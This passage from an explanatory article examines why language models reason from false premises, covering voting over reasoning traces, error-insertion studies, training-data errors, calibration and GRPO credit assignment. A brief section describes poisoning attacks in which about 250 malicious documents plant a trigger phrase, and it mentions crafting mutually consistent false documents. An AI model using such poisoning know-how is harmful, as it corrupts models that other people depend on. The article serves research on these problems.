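Now suppose that for one question in ten, all the model's traces rely on the same false premise. On these questions, a trace with no other mistake reaches the wrong answer, and only the 30% of traces that make another mistake reach the right one, by luck. Voting lowers accuracy on these questions from 30% for a single trace to less than 3% for the majority of 21, because the lucky traces are usually outvoted. Over all the questions, voting still raises accuracy from 66% to about 88%, but adding more votes cannot raise it above 90%.

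The votes don't help identify the affected questions either. They split about 70 to 30 in both groups, so the model looks equally confident when it is wrong.

In open-ended questions, independent slips do even less harm because they tend to produce different wrong answers. The right answer can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. But a false premise shared across traces concentrates the wrong votes on one answer. If a model makes up a premise after failing to recall the truth, the premise may change from trace to trace, and then voting can help.

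### What false facts do in real traces

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning on the same two sets of questions. They took 100 traces per question and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each fact separately, using web search. The model could leave a statement unjudged if it was too vague. People reviewed a small sample of its verdicts and found nearly all of them correct.

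The researchers dropped traces that contained no facts or contained facts the checker couldn't verify. They called a remaining trace clean if all its facts were true and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Even traces with a false fact often led to the right answer, and on SimpleQA-Verified they did so more often than the model's direct answers, which were right 20.6% of the time. That comparison is rough, because the traces that survived the filtering do not represent all questions equally. Traces without a false fact were still wrong more than half the time on SimpleQA-Verified, so avoiding mistakes in the chain doesn't guarantee a correct answer on questions like these. The facts in these traces mostly prime the answer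 rather than imply it, so a model can recall several true facts about a person and still get the one it needs wrong.

Question difficulty could explain the difference in accuracy between clean and hallucinated traces, even if false facts did not cause wrong answers. If a question is about an obscure painter, a model is more likely to get both her teacher and the final answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and excluding those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy in clean traces on the horizontal axis and in hallucinated traces on the vertical axis, then fitted a line. They reasoned that the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified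 and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

#### Could sampling noise explain the slopes?

Sampling noise alone can push such a slope below 1. An accuracy measured on 10 traces is only an estimate, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect at all, an ordinary least-squares line would have a slope of about

V / (V + e)

where V is how much the true accuracy varies between questions and e is the average variance that comes from sampling. Suppose true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V is 1/12. With 10 clean traces per question, e is 1/60 and the slope is 0.83. With 50 clean traces, it is 0.96.

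Noise alone could therefore produce slopes like 0.84 and 0.86 if most questions had only 10 to 12 clean traces. But each question had up to 100 traces, so many presumably had more clean ones, and noise probably explains only part of the result. The average difference between the two kinds of trace within a question would be a better measure, because sampling noise is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

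#### Selecting clean traces

If false facts do harm, choosing traces without them should improve accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with the traces they had already sampled.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Selecting clean traces improved accuracy by 12.2% and 5.1% in relative terms, but much of this came from choosing traces that stated any facts at all. Requiring the facts to be true added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points, far less than the overall gaps of 15 and 39 points between clean and hallucinated traces. One likely reason is that selection only chooses between traces for the same question, so it can't make a hard question easier. This suggests that much of the overall gap comes from how hard the questions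 are.

The method also needs a checker with web search, and a model with web search could look up the answer directly. The researchers suggest using the finding in training instead, by rewarding traces whose intermediate facts are true.

### Inserting a false step

An audit can show only that false steps and wrong answers occur together. To test whether a false step causes a wrong answer, researchers can insert a false step into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

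In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models maths word problems from GSM8K, each with the first part of a solution, and had them finish it. The partial solution was either correct or contained one false equation. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives half of them away. The altered solution said that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini reasoned correctly from this false premise, halving 54 to get 27, but the right answer is 28.

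The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Correct start | Start with a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so a difference of a few points may be chance, but the drop of 56 to 58 points in the smallest models is too large to be chance. When Gemini 3 Flash, whose score also didn't drop, was given a solution in which 40 − 7 was 89, it called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large corrected the same error without mentioning it, so a reader can't always tell from a trace that a model has rejected a premise.

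The false content seems to lower accuracy much more than the disruption to the solution does. Across the 13 models, a false equation lowered accuracy by 18 points on average. Adding true but useless remarks lowered it by less than half a point, and leaving out steps by about two. When Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct equation but added that the problem's author believed a false one, accuracy fell by about three points on average.

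#### Errors in a model's own trace

In that experiment, the models continued a solution that somebody else had written. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own traces instead. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems in maths, science and logic. They cut each trace at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and changed the last step. Some changes were errors, such as a wrong continuation or an invented mathematical fact. Others were harmless, such as a correct step by another model, or noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued each altered trace eight times.

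The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was the weakest, and changes near the start of a trace did more harm than later ones. One trace was given the false claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

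Such expressions of doubt became much more frequent right after a change, then returned within about five sentences to the rate in undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it added nothing false. When another model paraphrased the trace so far, it removed most of the doubtful remarks, and the reasoning model then continued in the same confident style. Its traces became shorter and its answers less accurate.

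Models write more when they have to recover from a false premise. An invented fact made the rest of the trace about 11% to 21% longer in seven of the nine models, 66% longer in the smallest, and almost 400% longer in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Recovery depends most on which model has to do it. QwQ-32B solved about 97% of the problems when it took over a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the small model solved only about 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

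These results probably make the models look more reliable than they are. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved without help. On a problem it can barely solve, a model has less to check a wrong step against.

#### When the whole trace points the wrong way

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much less favourable results with several of the same models. They tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths, science and coding. They started the model's trace with a long piece of unhelpful reasoning, rather than changing one step, and let the model continue. Some pieces were empty rambling, and some dealt with an unrelated question. Others solved a slightly different question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial when the task was to find p(8). The rest addressed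 the right question but contained mistakes that led to a wrong answer.

When asked directly, most of the models could tell that a piece of reasoning was rambling or about another question. They had much more trouble recognising incorrect solutions, and did worse at this than at solving the same problems from scratch. But recognising unhelpful reasoning did not mean that they could recover from it. Every kind reduced their accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant openings, where the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

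The p(6) case shows how a false premise works. The question is misstated at the start, but every calculation after that may be correct, so a model that checks each line against the one before will find nothing wrong.

The models seemed to check their work only within the line of reasoning they were already following. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, it stopped at least once to reconsider its current reasoning, but it never detected that it was working on the wrong question. When the inserted text was an incorrect solution or a full-length solution to the wrong question, ending it with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to no more than about half of the models' normal accuracy.

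The two studies are compatible because a single false premise is easier to reject when the premises around it are true. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a trace that was otherwise leading to the right answer, so most of the text still supported that answer. Yang and colleagues replaced everything the model would have written up to that point, often including the conclusion.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that early errors typically carry through to the end of a trace. But this is based on 601 traces that all ended in wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model makes an early error and recovers.

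#### Inserting the truth

Reasoning models sometimes doubt true premises, so their doubt is not a reliable sign that a premise is false. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted complete, correct solutions into the traces of three models on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. The models often questioned the solution, wrote thousands more tokens and sometimes settled on a wrong answer. One model wrote almost 3,000 more tokens before accepting the correct answer, 315, and gave lack of time as a reason for accepting it. This was a small preliminary study of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may behave differently.

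True information can help a model a great deal if it comes in another form. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), researchers cut off reasoning traces on hard maths problems just after an error and let a model continue. Its recovery rate was 60 to 70 percentage points higher with the correct solution as a reference than with the solution to an unrelated problem. The unrelated solution was no better than having no reference, so extra text alone did not help.

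### How often models recover from their own mistakes

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes itself. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared unaltered traces from open reasoning and instruct models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Developers train instruct models to follow instructions but not to reason at length. GPT-4o labelled each trace for seven kinds of failure, including invalid inferences and factual errors. The recovery rate is the share of traces with at least one failure that still ended in the right answer, so it estimates b.

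| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as instruct models in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, but less than half as often on LogiQA2. Nyandwi and colleagues think that quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on LogiQA2. Instruct models took more shortcuts there, which often worked.

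On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning models made invalid inferences in more traces than the instruct models did (51.1% compared with 41.4%), so their advantage came from recovering more often. In traces without a detected failure, both types were right 96 to 99% of the time. That is close to the assumption behind the break-even formula, but GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which may have made it more likely to detect failures in those that ended wrongly. The recovery rate also includes lucky guesses, because a right answer with wrong reasoning counts as one of the seven failures.

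Among the traces with a failure, those in which the model corrected an earlier step were right 39 percentage points more often than the rest. But when Qwen3-4B answered the same maths problems eight times each with reasoning on, its accuracy was about the same whether or not it expressed uncertainty. Saying "Wait" helps if the model then finds and replaces the false step, which it can do only if it has something to compare the step with.

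### Why mathematics is easier to check than facts

A maths problem usually gives a model several ways to check a line of reasoning. When a model reads that 42 + 14 = 54, it can redo the sum, solve the problem by another method, or put the final answer back into the question to see if it fits. The question and the rules of arithmetic contain everything it needs, so it can reach the conclusion without the false line.

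Factual errors are different because reasoning may not expose them. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. The correct year is 2018, but nothing in the question conflicted with 2019, and no rule would let the model derive 2018 from her name. The model can try to recall the year again, but if its weights encode 2019, it will keep getting 2019, just as a vote among 21 traces with the same false premise keeps producing the same wrong answer.

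Some facts constrain each other; for example, a person can't win a prize before being born. But such constraints usually rule out only the most extreme errors, whereas the constraints in arithmetic rule out every answer except one.

The recovery rates fit this explanation, since reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of flawed traces in mathematics but only 16.8% on MMLU-Pro. This is only weak support, because the benchmarks differ in other ways and some MMLU-Pro questions also require calculation.

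The experiments with inserted errors covered maths, science, logic and code, where a model can often work out that a step is wrong. Most of the inserted errors were also statements the model had no reason to believe. If a model believes a false claim, it will write it without anyone inserting it, and any check it makes will rely on the same weights that produced the error.

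## Why does training leave a model with false premises?

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. It can leave the model with a false premise because the text was wrong, or because the text contained too little about a subject and the model fills the gap with a guess.

### What the prediction objective rewards

At each position in the text, the training loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy.

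Suppose a question comes up many times in the training text, and the answer is wrong in a share q of cases. For simplicity, there is only one wrong answer, and nothing in the surrounding text hints at which answer will follow. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of x and the wrong one 1 − x, its average loss is

L(x) = −(1 − q) log x − q log(1 − x)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

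−(1 − q)/x + q/(1 − x) = 0, so x = 1 − q

The model learns to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the text. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the loss is lowest, at 0.61 (using natural logarithms), when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7. If it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 1.39, because the loss on each wrong answer in the text would be so high. Further training would lower the probability to 0.7.

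This calculation doesn't account for whether an answer is true. If 70% of the answers in the training data are wrong, the model learns to give the correct one a probability of 0.3. The theorem by Prystawski and colleagues doesn't account for truth either.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect real models to end up near this point. If scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss, training would keep doing so. A fully trained model should therefore be roughly calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. The paper proves a weaker version of this, at a single threshold. It also reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

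The model's answer also depends on how it picks tokens. If it samples in proportion to its probabilities, it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time when q is 0.3. If it always picks the most probable answer, it is never wrong when q is 0.3 and always wrong when q is 0.7.

Errors in the training text do less harm when they are scattered over many wrong answers, as in voting over many reasoning traces. If the text is right only 40% of the time and the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer appears 10% of the time, so the correct answer is still the most probable.

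Real text usually contains hints about its source, so a model can learn that encyclopedias give one answer and certain forums give another. The formula then applies to each kind of text separately.

### Does a model prefer the truth when both answers are equally common?

Correct solutions to maths problems all follow the same rules, so a model that learns the rules can predict them. Random mistakes follow no such rules, so the model has to memorise each one. This might give true statements an advantage beyond how often they appear in the training data.

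To test this, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions of the training text, the mistakes were random. In others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, which is called a coherent error.

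The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-writing program could have produced for that problem, an average of 12 in the random version. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the text scores 50%.

The table also includes a more common measure, pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution.

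| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models gave more probability to the correct solutions, and only when the mistakes were random. When the mistakes followed a coherent false rule, it did not favor the correct solutions. The results for coherent rules fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter, and shorter texts get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

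Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they favored false solutions. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, the share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

Pair accuracy makes the preference for correct solutions look much larger than it is. If a model with no preference gives 50% of the probability to the correct solution and splits the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every pair. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, while the correct solution's share of the probability was only 9 points above it.

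#### The withdrawn explanation

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the preference to compression. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the text, and one correct rule takes less space than a long list of unrelated mistakes. On this account, the preference for the truth should be stronger when the false rule is more complicated.

Krestnikov withdrew this idea after the new measure removed the support for it. When each type of problem had two false rules instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%. In another experiment, a single false rule required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The share in the largest model was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so more complicated rules did no worse than simpler ones.

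The 55.6% result is an exception to the main finding. The rule behind it added the same constant to the result of the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the solution correct. Although this error is coherent, models of every size preferred the truth, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why.

The predictability of errors in the training text seems to matter more than their complexity. Krestnikov tested this in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters by keeping the same list of possible wrong solutions and changing how the training text chose among them. When the choice was random, the models gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability. When a visible digit in the problem determined the choice, so that a model could learn it, that share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The models may have moved towards the false solutions or just become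 less sure of the correct ones. At 474 million parameters, the size for which Krestnikov reports this figure in most detail, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the rule picked.

When errors are coherent, a model's preference for them grows quickly as they outnumber correct solutions. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false solution. When the errors were random instead, with four for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

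Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered text didn't prefer the originals.

Krestnikov, the sole author of this preprint, studied models far smaller than commercial ones, mostly trained on artificial maths problems, and makes no claims about commercial models. On the web, a false rule also competes with text on neighbouring subjects, which these experiments largely left out. The results suggest that when a model answers correctly despite conflicting training text, it is probably mainly because the right answer is more common and the wrong answers vary.

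### Repetition, sources and denials

How much a model learns from each occurrence of a claim depends partly on the wording and the source, but the simple calculation counts every occurrence equally.

Repetition strongly affects what a model recalls. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through several stages of pretraining and found that, even early in training, the model was more likely to recall a fact the more often it occurred in the text. The study dealt with true facts, but the training loss doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so repetition should also make a model more likely to recall a false one.

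Models learn more from varied restatements of a claim than from exact repetition. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on new facts. Some models saw the same sentence repeatedly, while others saw restatements, questions and implications. The models trained on the repeated sentence could often give an approximately correct answer, but they did worse when they had to apply a fact or combine it with others. A model may therefore be able to recite a slogan that always appears in the same words but not reason from it. A misconception that people explain, joke about and give advice on is more likely to become a premise the model reasons from.

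#### Does the source matter?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been reliable. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources.

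In the first stage, statements from one source agreed with the rest of the training data. For example, one might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers would describe xyz as a queen. Statements from the other source were always wrong. One might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc didn't fit Socrates.

The second stage trained the model only on new statements from both sources. These statements were about new aliases, and no questions showed which were right. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model's answers relied more on statements from the source that had been reliable, though nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect was small but statistically clear. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

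If real models do the same with cues such as an encyclopedia's style, this should usually protect them from errors on unreliable sites, but it would also make errors in reputable sources more harmful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way if enough other text seems to support them. But they used only toy data, and one result is hard to explain. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one.

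#### Can a denial teach the claim it denies?

To predict the sentence "It is a myth that the capital of France is Cogolin", a model has to give "Cogolin" a higher probability after "the capital of France is". This does no harm if the increase applies only after words like "It is a myth that", but if some of it carries over to other contexts, training on the denial makes the model more likely to repeat the myth.

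In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that used "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. When the model was asked who an alias stood for, its answers showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements, as it should. Its answers about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, did not show this. Denials may have influenced those answers as much as assertions did, though the result would look the same if neither had much influence.

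Training on explicit corrections can help models reject false claims. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, finetuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary question-and-answer data mixed with 1,611 false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. On average, the models then rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims they hadn't seen, up from 45.8% before. Training on health claims alone also helped with other subjects, but less. The model rejected 84.2% of false health claims and 61.8% of political ones.

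Such models might refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation, and Raza and colleagues left that risk for later work. They also trained the models to respond to false claims rather than to predict web pages that debunk them, so their result doesn't settle what a model learns from denials in ordinary text.

### When much of the text is wrong in the same way

False claims do most harm when they agree with each other, because the wrong answers then add up instead of scattering.

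#### Common misconceptions

A model can learn popular myths from its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call a false answer that is likely in a model's training text an "imitative falsehood". GPT-3, for example, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

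Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. We would expect this from training to predict text if better predictors also reproduce the text's myths more faithfully. However, Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which may have made the largest models look worse.

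The mirror example also shows that a model's premises depend on the share of the text that states a claim, not the share of people who believe it. Few people seriously expect seven years of bad luck from breaking a mirror, but hardly anyone writes that nothing will happen. Fiction has a similar effect. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

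These figures are from 2021 and don't describe today's models. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But post-training includes reinforcement learning, which may add false facts.

#### Deliberate insertion

An attacker may need very little text to teach a model something harmful. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough at every size (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

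These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, not to believe a false fact. Little or no other training text contained that phrase, whereas a false claim about the capital of France would have to outweigh many true statements. The finding therefore applies better to obscure subjects, where 250 documents could be most of the relevant training text.

#### Facts that have changed

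Text can also become wrong after someone writes it. Suppose a football club had one coach for eight years and has had another for two. If the same number of articles appeared each year and none gave a date, 80% of them would name the former coach, and a model trained on them would learn to give the current coach a probability of 20%. Dates in the text help, but a model has to learn to use them.

To study this in medicine, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025) turned the conclusions of 16,501 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question, into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. For 512 questions, the verdict had changed over time. In 2011, for instance, there was not enough evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, a review had concluded that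 they may help a little.

Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. That is weak evidence by itself, since random guessing would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. But six of the eight matched the old verdicts at least slightly better than the new ones, and some cited decade-old reviews.

Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, one of the models, and found that older reviews were mentioned more often because they had had more time to spread across the web. This repetition favors outdated claims. Most of the new verdicts were published before the models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends, so the cutoffs can't fully explain the errors.

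### Facts that hardly appear in the text

A model can also state falsehoods after learning from text that contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts, so it can know the birthday only if it appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala discuss arbitrary facts like this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

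The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of your bird sightings was of a species you saw only once, then about one in five of your next sightings will probably be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A calibrated model still produces specific dates as often as the text does, but it can only guess the birthdays it hasn't seen.

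With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20% and a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%.

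The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem does not imply that errors are unavoidable, because a model can be trained out of calibration so that it answers "I don't know" whenever it would have to guess.

Common tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

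Reasoning rarely supplies an arbitrary fact that the model hasn't stored, but it can prevent other errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads words as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Which causes leave isolated errors, and which leave coherent ones?

Most of these causes tend to leave either isolated errors, which have no particular connection to each other, or coherent ones.

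| Cause | Usual result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes in the text | Isolated, and often harmless | They scatter, so the right answer usually stays the most probable |
| Rare facts | Isolated, and often different on each attempt | No rule connects one person's birthday to another's |
| Common misconceptions | Mostly isolated | The myths about mirrors and knuckles have separate origins |
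| Facts that have changed | Often coherent | The old facts were all true at the same time |
| Errors in a trusted source | Either | A source may contain separate slips or apply one false rule throughout |
| Deliberate insertion | Either | It depends on what the person writes |

Some misconceptions, such as those in astrology and conspiracy theories, belong to a system of false claims that support each other. If a model learns one of these claims from its training data, the data probably contains the others too. Someone who adds false documents to the training data can try to create such a system by making the documents agree with each other, as researchers do in synthetic document finetuning.

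Outdated facts are the least obvious case. A model that names a former prime minister as the current one may also name that government's ministers and describe its policies as current. Each statement is false, but together they give a consistent picture of the country a few years ago. But *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, so a model might also combine one year's government with another year's laws.

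You can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether it is out of date or made up. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters about people and companies in roles that change hands. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For another club, NK Lokomotiva, its answer matched no coach on record. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to distinguish these two kinds of error, and it scored between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on a model's uncertainty performed close to chance at detecting that a fact had changed.

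## Does training a model to reason remove false premises or add them?

A model picks up false premises in pretraining, before reinforcement learning turns it into a reasoning model. A chain of thought that relies on a false premise is more likely to end in a wrong answer and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning should make such premises rarer. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, training also reinforces false statements in any chain of thought that reaches the right answer. Experiments have found both effects.

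### How training can remove a false premise

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their work on maths. The model writes a group of rollouts for each question, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward R, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each rollout then gets a score called its advantage:

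A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if their advantage, A, is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further A is from zero, the more training changes their probabilities. Li and Ng (2025) point out in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that every token in a rollout normally gets the same advantage.

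Suppose a model is asked what climate the capital of France has, and it writes eight rollouts. Four start from the premise that the capital is Paris, and three of these reach the right answer. The other four start from the premise that it is Cogolin, and one of these reaches the right answer by luck. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

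| Premise | Right rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Paris | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| The capital is Cogolin | 1 | 3 | −2 |

On balance, training pushes the model towards the true premise, Paris, even though nobody checked it. This happens whenever rollouts with a false statement succeed less often than the rest of the group. That seems to be usual, since Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with a false fact reached the right answer less often than those without one.

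Training with an outcome reward improves factual answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA without giving it any documents. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also improved on other question sets, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. Its SimpleQA score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which may be due to chance.

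Training the original model on its own successful traces raised the TriviaQA score only to 63.8%, so reinforcement learning contributed something more. But the traces didn't look better reasoned after reinforcement learning. They were slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and where the trained model corrected an earlier mistake, it often just stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt scored the answers but did not count false statements in the traces.

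#### When every rollout shares the premise

GRPO can remove a false premise only if the model sometimes reasons without it. If all eight rollouts start from Cogolin and end in a wrong answer, all the rewards are 0. Each one equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Li and Ng prove more generally that, when rewards are 1 or 0, training does not move a model away from a wrong answer it always gives.

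The premises a model holds most firmly are therefore the hardest to remove in this way. The method also depends on the answer key, and if the key is out of date, training rewards the outdated premise.

### Credit for false statements in successful rollouts

Suppose one of the successful Paris rollouts mentions that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1950. (It was finished in 1889.) The date has nothing to do with the climate, so the answer is still right, and the false sentence gets the same advantage of +1 as the rest of the rollout. In a failed rollout, it would have got −1. Whether training encourages or discourages a false statement that doesn't affect the answer therefore depends on whether the rollout containing it happens to succeed.

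The size of the push depends on how many rollouts succeed. This table follows from the formula for a group of eight.

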